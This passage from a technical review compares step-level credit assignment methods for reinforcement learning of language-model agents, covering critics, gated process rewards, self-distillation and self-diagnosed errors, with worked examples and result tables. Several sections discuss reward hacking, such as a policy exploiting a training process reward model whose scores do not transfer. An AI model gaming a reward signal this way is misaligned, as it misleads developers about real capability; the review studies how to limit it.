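The ablations come from single training runs with the 4B model on BrowseComp-Plus. Without the credit from changes in value, accuracy was 30.0%, the same as with GRPO. Looking ahead over a moderate number of calls gave 34.7% and 35.6%, but the longest horizon gave 28.9%, probably because it credited calls for later progress that had little to do with them. Using the raw change in log-probability instead of the ratio gave 32.4%. Giving the step credit the highest weight tested also lowered accuracy, to 31.1%.

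The method needs one extra batch of scoring by the frozen model per run, but no critic or extra rollouts. Because the trainer doesn't normalize the credits within the group, they can still distinguish good calls from bad ones when every run fails. However, the method needs a short, known answer, which rules out most software tasks and any task with many acceptable results. It also measures how predictable the answer is rather than how well the evidence supports it, so a page that mentions the right name for an unrelated reason could earn credit.

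### VETTA: values for turns and tokens

VETTA returns to the older approach of training a critic to predict value. Chen and colleagues use one small critic with two outputs. One predicts the value before each turn, and the other predicts it before each token that the agent writes. The method applies generalized advantage estimation to both and combines them:

A(turn k, token j) = A_turn(k) + α × [A_token(k, j) − average of A_token over turn k]

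Subtracting the average limits the token part to redistributing credit within a turn. Suppose the agent's response before the canvas click has four segments, and the second is a false remark that canvas is waterproof, which lowers the predicted value from 0.6 to 0.3. In their setup (λ = 1 for tokens), each segment's advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted before it. In the sneaker run, where the final reward is 1, the advantages are 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, so with α = 1 the adjustments are −0.15, −0.15, +0.15 and +0.15. The false remark and the harmless segment before it therefore both get less credit than the segments that follow.

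The turn advantage doesn't necessarily penalize the canvas click either. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.95 for turns, so the estimate includes most of what happened later. With the values from the sneaker run and no discounting, the click gets

−0.3 + 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.95² × 0.3 = +0.35

The sign turns negative only if λ is below about 0.53. The estimate would then depend heavily on the critic's predictions, which are hardest to get right at the start of a long run, when most of what determines the outcome hasn't happened yet.

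With 7B agents, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld, 76.0% on WebShop and 52.2% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Turn-PPO, which estimates values only for turns, came closest on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, with 94.3% and 50.7%. Chen and colleagues report variation between repeated evaluations of the same trained agent, but not between training runs, so leads of one or two points are uncertain.

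The credit rules differed more in an ablation on WebShop with a 1.5B agent:

| Credit given to the agent | What the critic learned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn only | Turn and token values | 59.8% |
| Token only | Turn and token values | 67.4% |
| Turn plus token, not centred | Turn and token values | 55.0% |
| Turn plus centred token | Turn and token values | 72.8% |
| Turn only | Turn values | 68.0% |
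| Token only | Token values | 44.8% |

Centring changed the result by nearly 18 points. The benefit of token credit is less clear, because the best turn-only version reached 68.0%, and the turn-only method's result varied by eight points depending on what else the critic learned.

The saving in compute is easier to establish. Chen and colleagues built the critic from only the first two of the language model's 28 layers. This cut the critic's time per training step from 152 to 20 seconds on ALFWorld and from 92 to 8 seconds on WebShop. The smaller critic took about 4% of the training time, and the agents did better than with a full-size critic.

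### VeriGate: step scores only where every run fails

If the outcome reward already separates good runs from bad ones, an unreliable step score may do more harm than good. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, therefore use step scores only when outcomes carry no information. Their rule has three cases:

- If some runs succeed and others fail, use ordinary GRPO and ignore the step scores.
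- If every run fails, use the step scores.
- If every run succeeds, make no reward-based update.

If each of G runs succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. When an agent solves a task 5% of the time, eight runs all fail about 66% of the time. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5B model had no successful runs on 45.6% of the problems in one mathematics set before training, and none on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

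For these groups, the method adds up the PRM's scores from each step to the end of the solution and normalizes the sums:

cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + (score of the last step)

Aᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ − mean of all c in the group) / (standard deviation of all c in the group)

The table shows the average accuracy of the 1.5B model, calculated from its scores on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Average accuracy |
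|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Same, but only when every run fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gating rule | 21.7% |
| VeriGate with single step scores instead of sums | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gating rule matters most. It added 6.1 points to VeriGate and 16.7 points to the cruder method that multiplies the scores. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains over GRPO of 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 points, and most of the smaller model's gain came from one set of competition problems.

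The gate limits reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to solve the hard problems. On problems the agent still hadn't solved after a first pass of training, the share of correct answers stayed below 2% with both VeriGate and the product of step scores. Optimizing the product raised the training PRM's score to 0.51, but the same solutions scored only 0.03 under a different PRM. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, which suggests that VeriGate led to less exploitation of the training PRM.

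Summing future scores would also favor earlier steps in agent runs, which Agrawal and colleagues didn't test. If five equally good steps each score 0.8, the sums are 4.0, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8. After normalization, the first step gets +1.41 and the last gets −1.41, only because of their positions. A purchase at the end of a shopping run would be penalized even if it was as good as the earlier steps. The gating rule is easy to combine with a better step estimate, such as the change in value.

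### Training pairs built at a single step

The methods so far weight steps inside a policy-gradient update. A trainer can also construct a preference pair at one state and train the agent to prefer the better option. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, did this in an early use of step rewards for agent training. Their method, IPR, works as follows:

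1. Place the agent partway through a recorded expert run and let it choose the next action and finish the task.
2. Estimate the values of the expert's action and the agent's action by averaging five rollouts from each.
3. If the agent's action is worse by more than a set margin and its run also ends worse, record a pair.
4. Train the agent on these pairs, on pairs of complete runs and on the expert runs themselves, then repeat.

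The two halves of a pair share the same history and differ only from the chosen step onwards. But each half includes the rest of the run, so the update also affects later steps.

With Llama-2-7B on shopping, database and household tasks, IPR averaged 69.4, compared with 66.4 for ETO, which trains on pairs of complete runs. Removing the step pairs lowered IPR's WebShop score from 71.3 to 66.4, while removing the pairs of complete runs lowered it only to 70.2. IPR took three times as long to train as ETO. Its rollouts ranked the two actions correctly up to 82% of the time, judged by a hand-written scoring rule for WebShop. Replacing the rollouts with a trained reward model saved time but lowered the WebShop score to 68.9, losing more than half of the gain over ETO.

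*RRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer rollouts by deciding at each step how many actions to sample. It compares each new candidate's value with the value after the previous step, and stops sampling as soon as a candidate's value is at least as high. The best and worst candidates then form a training pair. In the shopping example, the search results page has a value of 0.6, so clicking the canvas shoe, at 0.3, would fail the test and sampling would continue. Clicking another link, at 0.9, would pass, and the two clicks would form a pair. When values are exact, at least one available action always passes, because a state's value is an average over the values of the actions available there, and they can't all be below their average.

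With a 2-billion-parameter agent, the results were as follows:

| Method | WebShop reward | Actions sampled per step | Database reward | Actions sampled per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 61.4 | 4 | 52.4 | 3 |
| Always five candidates | 61.2 | 5 | 54.7 | 5 |
| RRO | 62.9 | 1.86 | 55.1 | 1.64 |

The rewards are too close to show that RRO trains better agents than sampling five candidates per step, but RRO reaches similar rewards with about a third of the samples. Noise in the estimates limits these savings. With five rollouts per estimate, the canvas shoe would appear at least as good as the search results page about 25% of the time, and sampling would stop there. When the first candidate passes, it is both the best and the worst candidate, so the step produces no useful pair.

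The signal is also weak at the start of a run. On WebShop, only about 1% of the actions in the first third of a run raised the estimated value, compared with about a third of those in the middle. IPR and RRO both have to start new rollouts from the middle of a run, so they suit environments that the trainer can reset or replay.

### Choosing an estimator

| Method | Return to mid-run states? | Recurring states? | Runs it suits | Extra budget |
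|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-GRPO | No | No, but turns must match by position | Short, with a fixed script | Only the step scores |
| GiGPO | No | Yes | Short to medium, with few distinct states | Almost none |
| RewardFlow | No | Yes, and at least one success per group | As for GiGPO, if short paths mean progress | About 2 seconds per training step |
| iStar | No | No | Web tasks, puzzles and dialogues with better and worse runs to compare | A second language model, trained throughout |
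| TRACE | No | No | Long searches with a short, known answer | One batch of scoring per run |
| VETTA | No | No | Multi-turn tasks with enough data to train a critic | About 4% of training time with a two-layer critic |
| VeriGate | No | No | Tasks where whole groups fail; tested only on mathematics | A PRM, used on failed groups |
| IPR | Yes | No | Short, with expert runs available | Five rollouts per estimated action |
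| RRO | Yes | No | Short, with several plausible actions per step | Rollouts for about two actions per step |

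## Learning from the reasons behind a score

Suppose the shopping agent makes two mistakes. In one run it sets the price filter to 900 dollars instead of 90, and in another it opens a shoe's page without checking the material. A judge scores both steps 0.3. Training on that score makes both actions less probable, but it doesn't show the agent what to do instead. The lost probability goes mainly to whatever else the agent was already likely to do, which may be another wrong price limit. The judge's explanations, "the limit should be 90" and "check the material first", each give a specific correction.

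An agent can follow such advice during a run, as with the critics for software agents. It can also be trained on the advice, so that it later acts correctly without being given any.

### Why different mistakes get the same score

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument. Let Z be the guidance needed to correct a run and R the reward. The information that the reward carries about Z can't exceed the reward's own entropy:

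I(R; Z) ≤ H(R)

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information. In the paper's example, a model solving 2x + 5 = 13 may write 2x = 13 + 5 or jump straight to x = 3. Both steps score 0.2, although the first has a wrong sign and the second skips the working.

The inequality is correct, but it proves less than the example suggests. A continuous score can carry more than one bit, and in principle a scorer could give every kind of mistake its own number. Different mistakes get the same number because developers train scorers to rate quality. The inequality also applies to text. An explanation can carry more information than a score, but a fluent explanation of the wrong error may carry none. The advantage of language therefore depends on whether the feedback is correct, which only experiments can show.

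### STRIDE: restarting with the explanation in view

STRIDE trains two models together on mathematics. A generator writes solutions, and a verifier comments on each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. The verifier's only reward is for a correct prediction. When the generator has failed a problem in every attempt and the verifier has recognized the failure, training continues as follows:

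1. The verifier marks the first faulty step.
2. The generator restarts from that step and from each earlier one, with the comments in its context.
3. GRPO trains the generator on the new attempts, using only the correctness of their final answers.

If a wrong comment makes all the new attempts fail, their advantages are zero and the generator doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a guarantee against harm, but it covers only groups in which every attempt fails. In other groups, the update trains the generator to continue from a prompt that contains comments, and the generator may improve less when the prompt has none.

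These are the results on MATH-500 without comments at test time, for a 7-billion-parameter generator:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.6% |
| Restart at the faulty step, no comments | 74.8% |
| Restart at the faulty step, with comments | 78.5% |
| Restart at every step up to the faulty one, no comments | 79.1% |
| Restart at every step up to the faulty one, with comments (STRIDE) | 84.6% |
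| STRIDE with step scores added to the reward | 82.6% |

The comments added 3.7 points with one restart and 5.5 with several. Restarting from several steps without comments still added 4.5 points over GRPO, so the comments account for only part of the gain. TANGO, an earlier method that converts a similar verifier's comments into step scores, reached 81.4%. Its improvement over GRPO, using scores alone, was more than two-thirds as large as STRIDE's.

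Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the verifier. With an untrained verifier, it was 75.2%, barely above GRPO. The verifier located errors correctly in 8% of cases at the start of training and 68% at the end, as graded by another language model.

### SDPO: comparing predictions with and without feedback

Self-distillation needs no separate verifier. It trains a model to predict, without feedback, what it would have predicted with the feedback in view. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduces a version called SDPO:

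1. The model reads a question x and writes an answer y.
2. The environment returns feedback f, such as an error message. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, f includes that solution.
3. The same model reads x and f, goes through y again and calculates how probable each possible next token is at every position. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training moves the model's predictions without f towards its predictions with f.

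The model with feedback in its context is called the teacher, and the model without it is the student. The loss is

L = sum over positions t of KL(π(· | x, y before t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y before t))

where KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, and is zero when the two predictions agree. The trainer holds the teacher's predictions fixed during each update, so only the student moves. This amounts to a policy gradient with a separate weight for every possible next token:

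weight = log [π(token | x, f, y before t) / π(token | x, y before t)]

The formula resembles the implicit rewards described earlier, but it compares one model in two contexts instead of two models.

In the shopping example, each link counts as one token. Without feedback, the agent opens the canvas shoe with probability 0.5 and a rubber-coated shoe with probability 0.1. With "canvas is not waterproof" in its context, the probabilities become 0.05 and 0.6. The weights are then log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3 for the canvas shoe and log(0.6/0.1) = +1.8 for the rubber-coated one. The agent therefore learns to open the rubber-coated shoe, even though it never tried that link.

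Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on single answers and left long agent runs to future work. Across science questions and tool calls, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%. On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers.

The content of the feedback made a large difference on these programming problems:

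| What the teacher sees besides the question | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A successful solution by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

Showing the teacher the original attempt made it more likely to repeat that attempt. The model also has to be good enough to use the feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

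SDPO can also train on a single hard question while trying to solve it, because error messages provide a signal before the first success, when a pass-or-fail reward provides none. On nine very hard programming questions, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in context. SDPO reached a 22% chance of success with about a third as many attempts as either alternative. Nine questions are too few to show how general this speedup is.

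### SDPO on unseen problems

The programming comparison trained and tested the model on the same 131 problems, with half of each problem's test cases hidden during training. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) repeated it with half of the problems held out. The table shows the change in accuracy on the held-out problems after 200 training steps, in percentage points:

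| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO raised the 8B model's accuracy on its training problems by 18.4 points, even on hidden test cases. The model had learned correct programs for those problems without getting better at programming. This does not undermine the test-time result, because the aim there is to solve the same question the model trains on.

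In four of five experiments on science and tool use, training on one field with SDPO also lowered average accuracy in the others by 7.1 to 16.6 points. GRPO raised it by about one point in the same four cases.

A proof by Adhinarta and colleagues suggests why. Self-distillation improves the model in the same direction as an ordinary policy gradient if the teacher's probabilities are

π*(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

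with β a positive constant. This ideal teacher raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. A real teacher that has just read one correct solution will probably favor that solution over other correct ones. Consistent with this, SDPO left the 14B model with fewer distinct solutions per problem than GRPO did.

### A teacher that can solve the problem but not find the error

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested how a worked solution in its context affects a teacher model's performance. On mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times, the solution raised its accuracy from 1.1% to 64.2%. With the solution, the model also recovered from errors in a student's unfinished work in 88.5% of attempts, up from 66.0%.

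When asked whether unfinished work was correct so far, teacher models of three sizes recognized only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty examples. A teacher can bring an answer to the right conclusion by following the solution, without identifying where the student went wrong. The teachers' token predictions, which are a different signal from an explicit verdict, also didn't reliably separate correct from incorrect work.

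Removing the solution from the teacher's context often made no difference or helped. When the teacher saw only the problem, students scored 1.4 points higher with the 1.7B model, 15.2 with the 4B and 8.6 with the 8B than when the teacher also had the solution, though the 1.7B difference is within the margin of error. The large gains in these experiments came when the teacher used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and the student did not. The student was learning the teacher's way of reasoning rather than the content of the solution.

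A developer can test for this by repeating the training without the feedback in the teacher's context. If the gain remains, the feedback didn't cause it. The type of feedback also matters. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, lists positive results for error messages and critiques tied to specific steps, but harmful effects when models with a thinking mode learn from full solutions.

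### Generic and input-specific credit

Self-distillation can also reward words that have little to do with the problem. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) works out what its weights measure. If the model's predictions with and without feedback fit a single joint distribution, the weights of the tokens in an answer add up to

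log [P(f | x, y) / P(f | x)]

An answer can be scored by how much more predictable the feedback becomes once the answer is known. A good answer can raise this score, but so can stock phrases that usually accompany success. In one programming example, the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm.

The proposed correction, CREDIT, combines the same answer and feedback with an unrelated problem x′ and subtracts part of the teacher's log-probability:

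corrected weight = weight − λ log π(token | x′, f, y before t)

With λ = 0.1, a stock phrase with a probability of 0.9 under the unrelated problem gains only 0.01, while a specific word with a probability of 0.001 gains 0.69.

The correction adds about 1% to training time. It raised average accuracy on science and tool use from 66.0% to 67.0% with a Qwen model and from 63.8% to 68.2% with an Olmo model. More than half of the Olmo gain came from biology, where the margins of error are about 11 points. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 49.8%, but this experiment again tested the model on its training problems. Larger values of λ also removed useful credit and lowered the score.

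Shen and colleagues also tested a teacher whose context contained the student's own reasoning but no correct solution. Accuracy rose to 57.1% and then fell to 26.7%. They suspect that the teacher amplified errors in the student's reasoning because it had no reliable reference.

### Letting the outcome check the feedback

SDPO follows the teacher whether or not its advice works. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tests the advice first. The model makes an attempt, a judge writes a critique, and the model tries again with the critique in view. The trainer then teaches the model to produce the revised attempt directly from the original question, with

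weight = reward of the revised attempt − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose two of eight first attempts succeed, and so do all eight revisions. Each revision's weight is its reward minus the success rate of the first attempts, or 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. GRPO would compare the revisions with each other and give each a weight of zero, because they all succeeded. If a misleading critique leads to a failed revision, that revision gets a weight of −0.25, so the model learns to avoid it.

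Another method trains the model to predict the critique, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on first attempts, without feedback. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about who is lying.

| Training | Knights and Knaves | Shortest Path | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one attempt | 37.3% | 38.5% | 52.6% |
| GRPO, two attempts with a critique between them | 35.2% | 38.4% | 52.3% |
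| Learning from revised attempts | 80.2% | 83.0% | 54.8% |
| Learning to predict critiques | 88.0% | 90.5% | 56.7% |

Simply training on both attempts taught the model to use critiques, but its first attempts were no better than with ordinary GRPO. Learning from revised attempts worked less well when the judge's critiques were only "correct" or "incorrect".

The judge had 235 billion parameters, so its critiques may have supplied knowledge that the smaller model lacked. The gains were also much smaller in mathematics, where the test problems differ more from the training problems than they do for the puzzles.

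### SSPO: hindsight as a weight for search agents

For an agent, a teacher with hindsight may behave in a way that the student can't safely copy. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, August 2026) shows how large the difference can be. On 50 questions, the same search agent worked with three levels of information:

| What the agent sees | Correct answers | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
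| Question only | 46% | 17.7 |
| Question and key evidence | 82% | 3.5 |
| Question, evidence and answer | 96% | 2.4 |

A student trained to imitate the informed agent may learn to stop searching after a few turns, although it doesn't have the evidence that made stopping sensible.

SSPO, the method in this work, therefore uses the teacher only to adjust the penalties in failed runs. Before training, a stronger language model collects about five short pieces of evidence for each question. The teacher sees this evidence and the student's wrong answer. For each step of a failed run with a negative advantage A, the method calculates

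weight = min(P_student(step) / P_teacher(step), 1 + ε)

and replaces A with weight × A. If A is −1 and ε is 0.2, a search that the teacher finds twice as probable as the student does gets a penalty of −0.5. A search that it finds half as probable gets −1.2, because of the cap. The outcome still determines the direction of the update, so the good search becomes less probable too, only by less.

The probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the teacher gives each of 100 tokens a 5% higher probability, the whole step becomes about 130 times as probable and the penalty almost disappears. For long steps, the weight may therefore be closer to all-or-nothing than to a graded measure of quality.

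Broad searches with many terms tended to get larger penalties than focused searches for one fact. The method needs no separate scorer during training and adds about 5% to the time per step. With an 8-billion-parameter agent, it scored 15.7% on BrowseComp, 49.3% on GAIA and 73.0% on FRAMES, a test of multi-step factual questions. GRPO scored 13.6%, 47.3% and 69.8%.

The ablations used a subset of BrowseComp and only 50 training steps:

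| Training signal | Accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 12.8% | 36.1 |
| Direct imitation of the teacher | 11.8% | 30.9 |
| Teacher's weights for single tokens | 11.8% | 35.5 |
| Teacher's weights for whole steps (SSPO) | 14.5% | 37.5 |

Direct imitation shortened the searches, as expected. Generic feedback didn't help either. When the teacher was given only the fact that the answer was wrong, accuracy was 12.4%. This feedback mostly increased the penalty on the final step and gave little information about the earlier searches. When the teacher was given only the evidence, accuracy was 14.0%.

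*PBSD* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the choice of weights over imitation. Its teacher sees the correct answer, and the method uses Bayes' rule to interpret the teacher's predictions:

P(answer | question, run) / P(answer | question) = P(run | question, answer) / P(run | question)

If knowing the answer makes a step twice as probable, then seeing the step should make the answer twice as probable. TRACE, described in the previous section, measures the change in the step's probability, and PBSD measures the change in the answer's. The two measurements agree only if the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, which isn't guaranteed.

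PBSD adjusts both successful and failed runs, limits the size of each adjustment, and ignores scores near zero, where noise dominates. On 300 BrowseComp questions, a 30-billion-parameter agent scored 35.8% with PBSD, compared with 32.3% with GRPO and 30.2% with direct self-distillation.

### FAULT: pricing the agent's own diagnoses

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the explanation in words until the last moment and then turns it into a penalty. The method, FAULT, works as follows:

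1. After each run, the agent reads its own record and the outcome, and lists its errors. Each entry gives a type of error, the step and an exact quote from that step.
2. A program discards entries whose quotes don't appear in the step.
3. A statistical model compares successful and failed runs of the same task and estimates how strongly each type of error is associated with failure. The result is a price between 0 and 1.
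4. The trainer charges each run a limited penalty and divides it among the steps with errors.

The penalty for a run is

P = λ × sum over error types of (price × number of errors / number of steps)

with the sum capped at 1. Suppose a ten-step run contains one wrong argument, with a price of 1, and one skipped check, with a price of 0.5. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The wrong argument costs its step 0.10, and the skipped check costs its step 0.05. The two mistakes that both scored 0.3 at the start now have different effects on training.

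The penalty is always smaller than the reward gap between success and failure, so a failed attempt with no penalty can't score higher than a successful one with a penalty. The reinforcement learning update also leaves out the text of the diagnoses, which removes the direct incentive to hide errors.

The agent first learns to write diagnoses from examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter agent. The first three methods start from the same model, which was already trained on these diagnoses. SEED instead trains the agent on lessons drawn from finished runs.

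| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Search questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |
| SEED | 84.3% | 86.2 | 44.4% |

FAULT did best on the longer tasks and worst on the search questions, where runs have at most four steps and so there are fewer steps to divide credit among. Training a model to diagnose errors may also be useful in itself. GRPO reached 49.3% on ALFWorld when it started from the original model, 22 points less than when it started from the model trained on diagnoses.

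FAULT also gets a usable signal from more of the data. On ALFWorld, 95% of its groups had clear differences in credit between steps or runs, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO. To test whether credit was assigned to the right steps, Zhu and colleagues asked another language model to mark the decisive error in 300 failed runs. FAULT's largest penalty fell on exactly that step in 82 runs, and GiGPO's in 21.

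Before reinforcement learning, the agent placed the main error within two steps of the reference diagnosis only 48% of the time, below the researchers' 60% target, so the largest penalty still missed the marked step in most runs. The quote check can't fix this, because it only confirms that the agent wrote the quoted words, not that they were a mistake. A diagnosis written after the outcome is known may also count a step as a mistake when the agent couldn't have known better, such as opening a drawer that turned out to be empty.

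The penalty sizes have a similar weakness, since they measure association, not cause. An agent that is already lost may revisit the same rooms, so revisiting would get a large penalty even if it was only a symptom. There is little evidence that updating the penalty sizes during training helps. With fixed sizes, the agent reached 89.6% on ALFWorld, only two of 134 tasks fewer than with updated ones. Spreading the penalty over the whole run gave 77.6%, but that version differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of penalizing specific steps.

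## How much of the information in step rewards is used

The methods described so far use very different amounts of the information in a scorer's output. Best-of-N reduces all the scores to one choice between runs, while credit assignment gives each step its own weight. Comparing the methods requires a definition of "information", because a step signal can contain a lot of it under one definition and none under another.

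### Three meanings of information

Entropy measures how varied the scores are. A scorer that labels each step by a fair coin toss produces 20 bits of entropy over a 20-step run, the maximum for two labels, but those bits contain no information about the task.

The useful part is the information the scores add, beyond the outcomes, about which steps helped. This is the conditional mutual information I(S; Z | R), where S is the scores, Z is the steps that actually helped and R is the outcomes. The trainer already knows R, so once a run has ended, its scores can't add information about whether it succeeded.

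The agent learns only from the weights W that the trainer computes from the scores and outcomes. Calculation can't create information, so

I(W; Z | R) ≤ I(S; Z | R) ≤ H(S)

The gap on the right comes from noise in the scores and repetition of the outcome, and the gap on the left is the information the training method discards. Researchers rarely know Z, so they can bound these quantities or test them indirectly, but seldom measure them.

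### What a pass-or-fail result can carry

If a run succeeds with probability p, its result carries at most

H(R) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits per result, at most | Groups of eight where all results are the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |

GRPO gets no gradient from the groups in the last column. At a 5% success rate, 83% of the remaining groups contain exactly one success. The successful run gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failed runs gets −0.38, so half of the total weight falls on a single run, and any mistakes in that run get the same positive advantage as its other steps.

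Identifying the one decisive step among 20 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. This requires the results of at least 16 runs at a 5% success rate, or at least five at 50%. These are theoretical minimums, and real training needs far more runs.

*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how many groups were uninformative at the start of training a 1.5-billion-parameter agent. All eight runs failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld's household tasks and in 14 of 16 on WebShop. The untrained agent's average success rates of 7.6% and 4.4% would predict about 8.5 and 11 such groups. Average rates tend to underestimate the number because tasks differ in difficulty. If half the tasks are impossible and the agent solves the other half 10% of the time, its average success rate is 5%, but all eight runs fail in 72% of groups, compared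 with 66% if every task had a 5% success rate.

### How much more step scores could carry

A scorer that labels each step −1, 0 or +1 produces up to 1.58 bits per step, which is about 32 bits for a 20-step run and 254 bits for eight such runs. Best-of-eight uses these labels only to choose one of the eight runs, and that choice carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or about 1% of that maximum.

Real scorers supply much less information than they could. If good and bad steps are equally common and a scorer labels both kinds correctly with the same probability, each label carries 0.28 bits at 80% accuracy and only 0.03 bits at 60%. The scorer that Xu and colleagues trained for search agents was correct about 61% of the time. At that accuracy, the labels for 20 steps carry less than one bit in total, which may be why the scores helped only when training tied them to the outcome.

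How evenly a method spreads credit over a run also matters. Zhu and colleagues measure this by turning the absolute credits into shares qₜ that add up to 1 and calculating

normalized entropy = −(sum of qₜ log qₜ) / log(number of steps)

The result is 1 if every step gets the same share, as in GRPO, and 0 if one step gets everything. The step advantages in the sneaker run (0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, ignoring signs) give 0.93. FAULT concentrated credit the most, followed by GiGPO, then GRPO. A low value is useful only if the credit goes to the right step, and GiGPO's credit rarely did.

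### Why more scores need not mean more evidence

A PRM trained on outcomes scores every step, but all its evidence comes from past runs. Suppose it was trained on 100 runs in which the agent clicked on the canvas shoe, and 30 of them succeeded. It scores the click 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.05. The result of a single run is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46, so the score is a much less noisy estimate of the click's value than a single result. But when the PRM scores all 20 steps of a new run, those scores add no new observations of what happened.

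Lower noise is still valuable. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain why subtracting a baseline from the weights reduces noise without changing the average update. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so

sum over actions of π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) = sum of ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The trainer can subtract from the return any number that doesn't depend on the action without changing the average update, because that number is multiplied by a term that averages to zero. A value model can therefore serve as a baseline without biasing the update, even if its predictions are poor. Its predictions introduce bias only when they replace the rewards from the rest of the run, as in temporal-difference learning.

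A scorer trained on outcomes can also learn to predict them without judging any steps, as Fan and colleagues point out in their analysis of TIPS, the method that trains a judge on outcomes alone. For example, if failed runs are usually longer, a scorer can do well by counting steps.

New evidence has to come from another source. More rollouts add results, a program that inspects the agent's files adds facts about the environment, and a judge adds knowledge from its training.

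### Separating steps when every run fails

DM-PRM, the method in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, to judge whether each step made progress. The trainer standardizes these probabilities within each group and adds them to the advantage.

On ALFWorld, the judge's scores mostly didn't just repeat the run's outcome, even though the log it reads ends with the result. The type of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, and actions without effect scored the same in successful and failed runs. In groups where every run failed, steps that involved going somewhere new, opening something or handling an object made up a fifth of all steps but nearly all of the highest-scoring tenth.

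Adding these scores to GRPO raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0% in familiar rooms and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones, averaged over three training runs. On WebShop, the success rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time.

On WebShop, however, the trainer had to discard some of the information in the step rewards because it was misleading. An untrained agent buys the wrong products, so its purchases scored low while its searches scored high. Comparing all steps with each other taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues therefore compared purchases only with other purchases, searches only with other searches, and so on. Only the outcome reward then guided the agent's choice between kinds of action.

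### A tool-calling study where step rewards backfired

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee et al., 2026) trained agents to handle airline customers. The agent looks up reservations, changes bookings and talks to a simulated customer, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The training tasks come with a list of correct tool calls, so the first version of the step reward compared the agent's calls with that list.

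Analysing 5,952 runs, Modecrua and colleagues then checked how often each kind of call occurred in successful and failed runs:

| Kind of call | First reward | Successful runs | Failed runs | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 1.0 | 68.4% | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| Partly correct | 0.5 to 0.99 | 54.2% | 45.8% | 0.5 or more |
| Read-only lookup | 0.3 | 50.1% | 50.0% | 0 |
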